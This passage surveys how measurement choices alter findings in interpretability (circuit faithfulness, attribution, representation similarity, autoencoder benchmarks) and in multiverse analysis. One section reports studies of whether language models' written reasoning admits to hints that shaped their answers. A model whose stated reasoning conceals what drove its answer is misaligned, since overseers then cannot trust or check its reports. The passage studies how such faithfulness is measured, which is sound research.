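The score compares the full model's logits with its logits when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues obtained 87% by replacing whole components with their average activity at particular tokens. Miller and colleagues found that the score rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of components. It fell when they took the replacement activity from another prompt instead of using an average, and also when they ablated at every token. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which ablates connections at the tokens they specified, had a median score well over 100%.

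The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the right name leads by 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit on one prompt, and by 0.5 and 1 on another. Averaging the leads before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. A single prompt can have an enormous score when the full model's lead is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

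More data would settle one of these differences. Faithfulness rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the average activity, and that average converges as prompts are added. The other differences would remain, because they concern what the score measures. Miller and colleagues showed that even knowing a model's whole program does not determine which circuit is correct. They used a tiny model whose weights implement a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries nothing the program uses except each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero-ablation destroys this information and replacement from another input preserves it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero-ablation. Three automatic methods failed to recover the circuit defined by zero-ablation, but all three perfectly recovered the one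 defined by replacement from another input.

There is no general bound on how much such scores can differ between ablation methods. Each method runs the network on different internal values, and the network's output for one set of values does not, in general, limit its output for another. Every method must give the full model a score of 100%, but this does not constrain the score of any smaller circuit.

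### What a benchmark can standardise

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, removed much of this freedom by decree. They paired every prompt with one fixed altered prompt, which supplies the replacement activity, and they score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. At each size they calculate

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

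where $m$ is a difference in logits, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated.

They did not settle on a single measure of faithfulness, because they found that researchers had used the word for two goals. One is to find the components that help a model do a task. The other is to find all the components that affect its behaviour, including those that make it worse. They gave each goal its own score, where $k$ is the proportion of connections in the circuit:

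$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high circuit performance ratio (CPR) is good, and so is a low circuit-model distance (CMD). Suppose one method's circuits have $f=1.2$ at every size because they leave out components that work against the right answer, and another's have $f=0.95$. The first method scores better on CPR (1.2 against 0.95), but the second scores better on CMD (0.05 against 0.2). The two measures can rank methods differently only when some circuit outperforms the full model ($f>1$), because otherwise CMD is exactly 1 − CPR.

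On the benchmark, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the slope over several steps did best overall on both scores. A method that learns which connections to keep was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR. The choice of ablation still influences these rankings. On the two-name task in GPT-2, ordinary edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with activity from the paired prompts and 0.29 when it searched with average activity. Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with paired prompts to do better, because the benchmark also uses activity from paired prompts to test circuits. Standardising made the methods comparable, but only under one chosen definition.

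Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, later tested whether these scores pick the better of two circuits of equal size. They counted a circuit as better if it more often reproduced the full model's answers on unseen prompts, and they scored faithfulness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. The circuits came from four automatic methods applied to four language-model tasks. When the replacement activity came from other prompts, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, and in 18.0% of pairs pooled over the four methods. The pooled rate rose to 27.6% with average activity and 41.2% with zeros. With activity from other prompts, scoring by logits or probabilities instead of the divergence made little difference to the pooled rate.

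The rates for averages and zeros should be treated with some caution, because the test on unseen prompts itself used activity from other prompts and so favoured that kind of ablation. The errors in the 13.2% to 24.4% range were also small. On average, the worse circuit reproduced the model's answers one or two percentage points less often, and with only 100 test prompts, some of that difference could be sampling error. Zero-ablation made larger errors on circuits that Geng and colleagues created by altering a known circuit for completing a year. It misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the worse circuit reproduced the model's answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

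They attribute the errors to the replaced activity, which changes the circuit's inputs. To test this, they restored some of the original activity outside both circuits for 100 persistent errors. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and counted any restoration that reliably swapped the two circuits in the ranking, so 96 is a generous figure. The result still shows that the ranking depends on the circuits and on the activity outside them.

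### Many explanations with a perfect score

A measure with one agreed definition can also fail to single out one explanation, because many may score equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or of two bits. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each reproduced the exclusive-or perfectly on its own.

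They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to every neuron in a way consistent with the neuron's activity. Circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, and 45,543 in total. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. An algorithm can compute exclusive-or as "either bit, but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". With two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places in the network where one of them fitted perfectly, meaning that changing one of the algorithm's intermediate values had the same effect as changing the matching neurons.

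As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less capacity unused, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

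These counts treat two circuits that differ by a single connection as rival explanations, so they overstate how much the explanations vary. The networks are also far simpler than language models, and nobody can enumerate every circuit in a large network. But every circuit was tested exactly and against the same criterion, so neither noise nor competing definitions can explain why more than one passed. The 85 perfect circuits must agree on the network's outputs, and any neuron that appears in all of them would be a finding that doesn't depend on which circuit is chosen. Méloux and colleagues add that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the purpose is to predict or control the network. They note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same results.

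In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. They used the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.56 when they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset and 0.80 when they paraphrased them. Redrawing prompts tests how precisely a circuit has been estimated, so more data should raise the first figure.

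Other changes altered the definition. For the year-completion task in one Llama model, the researchers switched from average activity to activity from an altered prompt, and from the sum of a connection's effects across prompts to the median. The resulting circuit of 10 connections shared three with the original circuit of 28, yet each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found similarly little overlap across a much larger grid of settings. The difference in size partly explains the small overlap between the two Llama circuits, since circuits of 10 and 28 connections can't have a Jaccard index above 0.36. For the task with two names, the circuits overlapped just as little but reproduced fewer than a third of the model's answers, so the disagreement there was mostly between poor explanations.

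### Feature attribution

A *feature attribution* scores how much each part of an input, such as a word or a loan applicant's salary, contributed to one prediction. Popular methods calculate these scores differently. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over the possible orders.

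For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one said they often met explanations that disagreed about the same prediction. Almost all of them thought the raw numbers could not be compared between methods, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One measure the researchers built from these answers is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features have an agreement of 0.6. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

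*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the median rank correlation between methods in that study was below 0.5, although many people treat the methods as interchangeable. It argues that most of this disagreement is to be expected because the methods compute different quantities. A conflict is evidence about the methods' reliability only if they explain the same output, use the same reference input and remove features in the same way.

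Suppose a loan model uses only an applicant's salary, and in the data the tax an applicant pays always determines their salary. If we remove a feature by substituting a random applicant's value and leaving everything else alone, only removing salary has any effect, so salary gets all the credit. If we instead fill in the missing value from what the remaining features imply, either feature alone is enough for the prediction, and averaging over the two orders in which the features can be removed gives each half the credit. The first method shows which inputs the model uses, and the second shows which inputs carry the information that the prediction depends on.

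*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to this choice and to the treatment of interactions. Suppose a model approves a loan only when salary and credit score are both high. Removing either one from a successful application loses the approval, which suggests full credit for each. Adding just one to an application that has neither does not win approval, which suggests no credit for either. SHAP averages these results and gives each feature half the credit. The definitions of redundancy similarly differ in how they divide the joint effect in the AND gate.

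These methods must give identical answers if they use the same reference population, the features are independent, and the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Removing a feature then has the same effect whichever others are present and however one fills the gap. Dependence between features and interactions inside the model allow the methods to diverge, and a researcher can check for both. *GRANITE* uses a related idea to look for regions of the input space where explanations agree. The axioms for attribution also conflict, as they do for redundancy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy even a short list of intuitive requirements, one of which is that the attributions add up to the prediction.

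### Scores for attributions

If attributions disagree, one might hope to score each for faithfulness and keep the best. Two common scores start from the words that an attribution ranks highest. *Sufficiency* is the confidence that a classifier loses when it sees only those words, and *comprehensiveness* is the confidence it loses when it sees everything else. With $s(x)$ for the confidence on the full text, $x^R$ for the chosen words and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the rest:

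$$\mathrm{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^R),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that the review "great, never boring" is positive. Two attributions each pick out one word of the review.

| Chosen word | Confidence with this word only | Confidence without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
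|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| never | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

"Great" is the better explanation by sufficiency, which measures whether a word is enough for the prediction. "Never" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, which measures whether a word is necessary for it. Both scores are exact, so they conflict because they measure different things.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third, *infidelity*:

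$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input and $\phi$ is the list of attributions. The score is the average squared difference between the output change predicted from the attributions and the actual change. Shanklin and colleagues argue that all three express the same requirement, that an explanation should accurately represent the model's behaviour. The requirement leaves open which altered inputs to test, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results. One has to justify those three choices by what the explanation is for. On Shanklin and colleagues' account, the scores are therefore not better and worse estimates of a hidden true faithfulness.

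Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do constrain each other. Subtracting one from the other cancels $s(x)$ and leaves the confidence on the chosen words minus the confidence on the rest:

$$\mathrm{COMP}-\mathrm{SUFF}=s(x^R)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

This score can't exceed 1, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They came close to that maximum without improving any explanation, by exploiting the fact that a fragment of a review doesn't look like a full review. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a full text, the highlighted words alone or the remainder. The original classifier answered as before on full texts. They set the confidence in its original prediction to 100% on highlighted words and to zero on remainders.

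When a model was altered to detect fragments of film reviews and treat them differently, one attribution method's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for real reviews stayed the same. The score for words highlighted at random rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best genuine method scored without the alteration. People want an explanation of how a model handles real reviews, so the unchanged behaviour there matters even if the altered system is a different model and the scores correctly register its new behaviour on fragments. An ordinary classifier has no such detector, but its scores also depend on inputs like "great, boring", which may never have appeared in its training data.

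### Similarity of representations

Researchers often ask whether two networks represent inputs in similar ways. They run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations in two tables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The tables may have different numbers of columns, and unit 5 in one network needn't correspond to unit 5 in the other, so comparing them entry by entry would be pointless.

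*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) gets around this by comparing overall patterns of variation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X_1^\top H X_2\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_1^\top H X_1\rVert_F\,\lVert X_2^\top H X_2\rVert_F}$$

where $H$ subtracts each column's average and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes two alternatives. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) calculates how far apart every pair of inputs is in each network, and asks whether the two networks rank the pairs in the same order. *Procrustes* similarity rotates and reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining distance. A fourth approach asks how well a linear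 regression can predict one network's activations from the other's.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose network A has five independent units that all vary equally. Network B has the same five, but one varies three times as widely. Network C has exact copies of four of them and lacks the fifth.

| Similarity to A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Procrustes, after matching overall scale | 0.87 | 0.89 |
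| Variance of A that a regression predicts | 1.00 | 0.80 |

C is much closer to A than B is by CKA, but B is closer by regression because it contains everything in A and C doesn't. CKA is low for B because the one large unit dominates the overall pattern, whereas a regression rescales that unit. Whether the rescaling should count as a difference depends on whether the question is about the geometry of the activations or the information that could be read from them.

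*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close to 1 guarantees high Procrustes and regression similarity, a partial counterpart to the bounds on redundancy. A researcher who finds very high CKA can therefore claim similarity under all three measures. High regression similarity, however, guarantees nothing about CKA, as network B illustrates. The paper also explains that RSA and CKA usually rise and fall together because duplicating or rescaling a feature changes its weight in both. They can still rank models differently because they process the weights differently.

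*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) used RSA, CKA and Procrustes to rank 27 representations by their similarity to a reference. The representations included trained models and simple controls that involve no learning, such as spectral features. All three measures produced much the same ranking, but much of this agreement came from the large gap between the trained models and the controls. Without the controls, the measures disagreed substantially about which trained models were most similar to the reference, and CKA moved several of them up or down. Any of the three is therefore probably adequate for testing whether a trained model is closer to the reference than a crude baseline, but the choice matters when ranking trained models. Naming the measure also doesn't fully specify the method, because RSA leaves open how to calculate distances and which statistic to use to compare them.

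### Sparse-autoencoder quality

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each unit will stand for one recognisable concept. Because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, researchers judge an autoencoder by indirect tests, such as whether a handful of its units are enough to identify the language of a text.

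Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these tests from the most widely used suite. The tests' rankings broadly agreed when the autoencoders were very different, with a rank correlation of 0.44. The correlation was 0.08 when the autoencoders were variants of one design, which is the comparison researchers usually need. One test's ranking when it could use a single unit even correlated negatively (−0.4) with its ranking when it could use ten.

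Some of the disagreement is noise. Chanin trained each of the four variants three times from different random starting points, and on several tests a different variant won in each of the three sets of runs. More runs would help with this. But two of the tests seem to measure the wrong thing. Both ablate the units most closely tied to a concept and check whether the effect is confined to that concept. When Chanin ablated 500 units at a time, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

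Unlike the rival definitions of redundancy, these tests are all meant to estimate the same thing, and Chanin could partly check whether they do. He built artificial activations out of 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them. One of the two suspect tests correlated negatively with true quality when it ablated many units. The test that held up best over the whole audit uses 113 datasets, while an older version uses five. Even with known features, true quality can be defined in two ways, by whether an autoencoder's units point in the right directions or by whether they activate at the right times. Chanin couldn't check two of the six tests this way because they need real language.

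### Chain-of-thought faithfulness

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers want to know whether this text faithfully reflects what determined the answer. A common test inserts a hint into the question and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint as a factor. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same set of responses and obtained faithfulness rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. Model rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one classifier and seventh under another, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

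Young attributes the differences between classifiers mainly to what each one counts, though classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. Some count any mention of the hint, while others count only reasoning that gives the hint as a basis for the answer. "The hint suggests B, but I'll work it out myself" would count under the first standard but not the second. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other researchers who don't classify the text, but instead cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. These methods test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether the reasoning acknowledges using a hint.

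The looser standard for acknowledging a hint requires the reasoning to mention it, and the stricter one requires the reasoning to give it as a basis for the answer. Reasoning that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one, so a model's rate under the stricter standard can't exceed its rate under the looser one. The two standards can still rank models differently. If one model mentions hints 90% of the time and gives them as a basis for its answer 60% of the time, and another has rates of 80% and 75%, the first is more faithful by the looser standard and the second by the stricter one. Published rates from studies with different classifiers therefore can't establish which of two models is more faithful.

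## Deciding which alternative analyses to run

A researcher who knows several defensible ways to measure something can run a multiverse analysis instead of relying on one of them. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues divide the work into four steps. The researcher lists the decisions that could have gone differently, finds legitimate alternatives for each, removes implausible or invalid combinations, and runs the rest. Each complete combination of choices is a *specification*. Choosing specifications is harder than running them, which mostly takes computing time, because including too many can hide a real effect and including too few can leave a false one undetected.

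### A worked example from psychology

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method with data from two studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius. The first study, of 275 women, reported that single women in the fertile part of their cycle were less religious than other single women, and that women in relationships showed the opposite pattern (p = 0.012). The second, of 502 women, reported the same result (p = 0.004).

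Steegen et al. identified five arbitrary decisions in how the questionnaire answers were turned into these results. Where possible, they took the alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so those researchers would have little reason to call them unreasonable.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate when the next period starts | 2 (3 in the second study) |
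| Whether women who are "dating or involved with only one partner" count as single, as in a relationship, or not at all | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which estimate of cycle length | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who are unsure of their dates | 2 |

For the first study, this makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty are incoherent because they use one estimate of a woman's cycle length to decide whether to exclude her and another to predict her next period. Removing these leaves 120, and removing the incoherent combinations from the second study reduces its total from 270 to 210.

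The effect was significant in only 7 of the 120 specifications for the first study, and Steegen et al. concluded that it was too fragile to take seriously. In the second study it was significant in 88 of 210 (42%), so it is useful to look at which choices made the difference. Most results were nonsignificant when the analysis counted women who gave the ambiguous answer about dating as being in a relationship. When it counted them as single or excluded them, the result depended largely on which days it counted as fertile.

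Steegen et al. recommend using this information to "deflate" the multiverse. A clearer question about relationships would have removed one decision and reduced the 120 specifications to 40, and a better theory of fertility would have removed others. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, prevents them from choosing the specification that gives the best result, but it doesn't deflate the multiverse, and readers still don't learn what the others would have given.

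### Specification curves

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015; final version 2020) describes a related method. Researchers include a specification only if it fits the theory, is likely to be statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. For example, taking the logarithm of $x+1$ and of $x+1.1$ count as one option. They then plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one.

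Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a study that found that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take those storms less seriously. They ran 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant.

The 37 significant results out of 1,728 are hard to interpret. About 5% of independent tests would be significant by chance, but these tests all use the same storms, so their results are correlated. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the storms, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles, which gives a joint p-value of 0.85, so the real data look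 much like data with no effect.

A second example shows that agreement between specifications can be weaker evidence than it seems. In a field experiment, employers received fictitious résumés with either distinctively Black names or other names. In all 90 specifications, the estimates showed that Black names led to fewer calls from employers, yet a joint test of the estimates' signs gave only p = 0.125. Because the test counts ties as half, this means that about a quarter of the shuffled datasets were also unanimous. This can happen because a chance difference between the two groups of résumés affects every analysis of them. The stronger evidence was that 85 of the 90 estimates were also significant, which almost never happened after shuffling (p < 0.002).

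The shuffling test assumes *exchangeability*, which here means that any hurricane could have received any name. That is doubtful for part of the period, because Atlantic storms had only women's names from 1953 to 1978. Shuffling names only among storms from the same naming period would be safer.

Vesely and Andreella (2026) point out in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* that a significant joint test supports only the claim that at least one specification has a non-zero effect, and that the test's theoretical justification covers only linear models. Their method also gives a lower bound on how many specifications have an effect and identifies which ones, correcting for the number tried. A researcher can then choose a specification after seeing the results without inflating the false positive rate. They designed the method for clustered data,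 such as repeated measurements of the same people. Activations from many tokens of the same prompt are also clustered.

### What the share of specifications means

In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalysed a study that Cassee had co-written on how automated testing changes the way programmers review one another's code. They varied nine analysis decisions and left out options that violated known statistical assumptions. Only 6 of the 3,072 specifications reproduced the published results.

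Cassee and Feldt chose the specifications rather than sampling them at random, so the 0.2% is not the probability that the original study was right. The percentage depends on how many options they listed for each decision. If they had listed three more variants of an option that never reproduces the result, it would have fallen without anyone learning anything new. Their more informative finding is that each of the nine decisions could change the outcome.

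Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) argue in *IPMAN* that estimates should be read together with the choices behind them rather than on their own. A smooth curve showing how often each estimate occurs encourages people to read the estimates on their own, because it looks like a probability distribution, but the most common estimate is no more likely to be correct than a rare one. A specification curve shows the choices, but with 1,728 specifications it is nearly unreadable. *IPMAN* instead draws a decision tree and prunes it until only the most influential choices remain.

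### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort choices by what a researcher has reason to expect before seeing the results. Options are *equivalent* (Type E) if they measure the same thing about equally well, target the same effect and estimate it with similar precision. These belong in one multiverse. Options are *non-equivalent* (Type N) if some are worse for the purpose or target a different effect. The researcher should use the best one and put any others in a separate analysis. A choice is *uncertain* (Type U) if the options may well differ but nobody can say which is better. Del Giudice and Gangestad also recommend exploring these options separately.

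Noisy measures are a common kind of non-equivalent option. In a study of teenagers' well-being and technology use, Orben and Przybylski built more than 15,000 measures from parts of longer questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning about 80% of the variation in its scores was signal. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single question from it has a reliability of about 0.14. Measures this noisy make any real effect look smaller, so adding thousands of them makes a finding look weaker even if it is true.

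A few such choices are enough to fill a multiverse analysis mostly with inferior specifications. If five decisions have three options each, and one option is clearly best for each decision, only one of the 243 specifications (0.4%) uses the best option every time.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation increases depression with a true standardised effect of 0.20. Four blood markers measure inflammation, one of them badly. They first ran every combination of 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01. Only 27% of the effects were significant, and some of those had the wrong sign. A reader would probably conclude that inflammation has no effect.

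Averaging several markers is more reliable than using one. Age influences both inflammation and depression, so the analysis has to adjust for it. Whether to adjust for fatigue was harder to decide, because the data could not distinguish between two causal models. In the artificial data, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Adjusting for it then creates a false negative link between them, because among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be depressed. But if inflammation caused depression partly by making people tired, adjusting for fatigue would correctly isolate the direct effect.

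They therefore ran two multiverses of six specifications each. Without the adjustment for fatigue, all six effects were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, slightly below 0.20 because the markers are imperfect. With the adjustment, they lay between −0.04 and 0.01. In real research nobody would know which set was right. But the separate results, unlike the median of 0.01, would show a reader that the disagreement is about the role of fatigue, which someone could investigate.

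### When the choice is a definition

The choice of redundancy function combines features of two of these types. The definitions are non-equivalent because they pick out different quantities, but as with an uncertain choice, there is no agreement on which is best. No experiment could show whether MMI or $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ is the correct definition of redundancy, in the way that one could show whether fatigue causes depression. For both types, the advice is to keep the analyses separate. Del Giudice and Gangestad quote a 2018 version of the specification-curve paper that makes the same point about control variables, calling analyses with and without them "different answers to different questions".

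Averaging makes sense when several measures are noisy readings of one thing. If four questionnaires each correlate at 0.60 with a trait and their errors are unrelated, their sum correlates with it at 0.83, because the errors partly cancel. The gap between MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ isn't error, so averaging them doesn't bring this benefit. With two sources and one target, the average of two nonnegative decompositions is another point on the segment between zero and maximum overlap, so the researcher has in effect introduced a new redundancy function that nobody has argued for.

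The average also depends on how many definitions happen to favour each end of the segment. The two pairs of Gaussian sources whose ranking reversed between MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ make this plain:

| Synergy in bits | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| MMI | 0.208 | 0.260 |
| Average of $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ and MMI | 0.166 | 0.149 |
| Average of $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$, MMI and BROJA | 0.180 | 0.186 |

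BROJA equals MMI for these variables, so including it adds no information, but it changes which pair has the higher average. A majority vote among the definitions has the same weakness.

Reporting the definitions side by side avoids these problems. It also keeps readers from calling a result half robust when it holds under every equivalent choice with MMI and fails under every one with $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$. Such a result is a stable finding about MMI synergy and a stable negative finding about $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ synergy. A researcher who wants a single verdict can still ask whether the result holds under all the definitions, without averaging across them.

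### A grid for synergy between attention heads

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether pairs of attention heads in a model's middle layers have more synergy than pairs in other layers. The sources are the current activity of the two heads, and the target is the later activity of one of them. The researcher models all three as Gaussian. Using one head's later activity as the target keeps this an ordinary PID and avoids the spurious synergy that MMI finds between unconnected heads when the target is the next state of both. Under any nonnegative definition, a head that carries no information about the target on its own can contribute to synergy only if it is informative in combination with the other head.

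The full grid has two units, three activity measures, two time lags and three redundancy functions, or 36 specifications.

| Choice | Options | Type | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attention heads; feed-forward blocks | Non-equivalent | Keep heads, and study feed-forward blocks separately |
| How to measure size | L2 norm; L1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) | Equivalent, if a check confirms it | Same multiverse |
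| Size or direction | Size of the output; its position along the head's main direction of variation | Uncertain | Separate analyses |
| Time lag | One token; two tokens | Uncertain | Separate analyses |
| Redundancy function | MMI; BROJA; $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ | Non-equivalent, with no agreed best | Drop BROJA as a duplicate, and report the others side by side |

The unit is the easiest choice, because the question is about heads. The activity measure takes up two rows because its three options don't all differ in the same way. The L1 and L2 norms both measure the size of an output, and a researcher can check that they rise and fall together from token to token before calculating any synergy. Del Giudice and Gangestad vetted their weakest blood marker in this way, using its correlation with the other markers rather than with depression, so the check could not favour the result they wanted. Choosing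 between size and direction is harder, because size ignores direction and a measure along one direction misses whatever the head writes in the others.

The choice of time lag is uncertain because a token is not a fixed unit of time, since some words are one token and others are several. Activity two tokens apart will usually be less closely related, so the information in bits will probably fall, but nobody can predict whether the order of the layers will change. BROJA does not need to be run because it must equal MMI in this setting.

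Removing the feed-forward blocks leaves 18 specifications, and then removing BROJA leaves 12. Suppose the middle layers have the most synergy in all six specifications with MMI but in only one of the six with $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$. Pooling them gives 7 out of 12, or 58%, and adding BROJA back would raise this to 13 out of 18, or 72%. Neither percentage is useful to a reader. Reporting the counts for MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ in separate columns shows that the result depends almost entirely on the definition of redundancy.

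The researcher should also run a joint test separately for each definition. This could involve shuffling the layer labels among the heads and counting how often the middle layers stand out as much as they do in the real model. Shuffling individual heads' labels assumes that, without a real layer pattern, any head could carry any label. But heads in the same layer may resemble one another because they read the same input, so shuffling whole layers is better.

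### Padding, trimming and missing alternatives

A critic can make a finding look fragile by adding poor specifications to a multiverse analysis. *IPMAN* recounts a dispute over an analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas with 3.6 billion specifications, which they took as evidence that political science research lacks robustness. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications violated the assumptions of regression analysis. The estimates became more stable when most of the unjustified ones were removed. Replications can be abused in the same way. Bryan et al. (2019) warn in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that a replicator's choice of analysis can make a real effect seem to disappear.

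Someone defending a finding can trim the multiverse to the specifications that support it. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues recommend studying a small set of important decisions when running every analysis would take too much computation, but they acknowledge that choosing those decisions is another researcher degree of freedom. They advise researchers to preregister the set and to report specifications that fail to run, which published papers usually omit. In a study of synergy, these might include a BROJA optimisation that does not converge.

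Del Giudice and Gangestad's classification allowed them to discard about 99% of their own specifications, so it may seem to give researchers an excuse to drop analyses. They respond that researchers must justify each classification publicly, with evidence or theory. This exposes bad reasons to criticism but doesn't stop a researcher from finding good-sounding ones. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes having independent researchers help judge the alternatives, which is a stronger safeguard. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers who disagree about which specifications are valid could each publish a curve. If the two curves lead to different conclusions, the disagreement is about theory or statistical validity rather than which few results each side chose to report.

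Even honest researchers will miss some alternatives. Simonsohn and colleagues concede that nobody can think of every valid analysis in one sitting, and argue only that a long list is better than the handful of results in a typical paper. A study by Breznau and colleagues (2022) provides evidence that the omissions matter. Many teams analysed the same data, as in Silberzahn and colleagues' earlier study of football referees, and the researchers coded each team's choices. According to Balaji and colleagues, the factors Breznau and colleagues identified explained 2.6% of the variance, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance may come from combinations of recorded choices, but a list of the obvious decisions could still miss most of what makes analysts disagree.

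### What changes when AI agents run the analyses

AI agents can now produce hundreds of complete analyses of one dataset, which helps researchers find alternatives they might otherwise miss. Balaji and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertran and colleagues (2026) in which agents chose their own approaches. The researchers recovered 1,120 decisions from these analyses, and about a third fell outside the categories they were using. At least one of those decisions changed a conclusion, and a grid drawn up beforehand would not have included it.

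Sorting the analyses then becomes the main work. Balaji and colleagues built *ForkSCOPE* to extract the decisions from each agent's code and written report and group the ones that answer the same question. It can also find decisions in the code that the report omits. Its viewer shows where the analyses diverge but hides how each option affects the result. Reviewers can therefore judge whether an option is defensible without knowing which result it favors, which makes it harder to add or drop options to get a preferred result.

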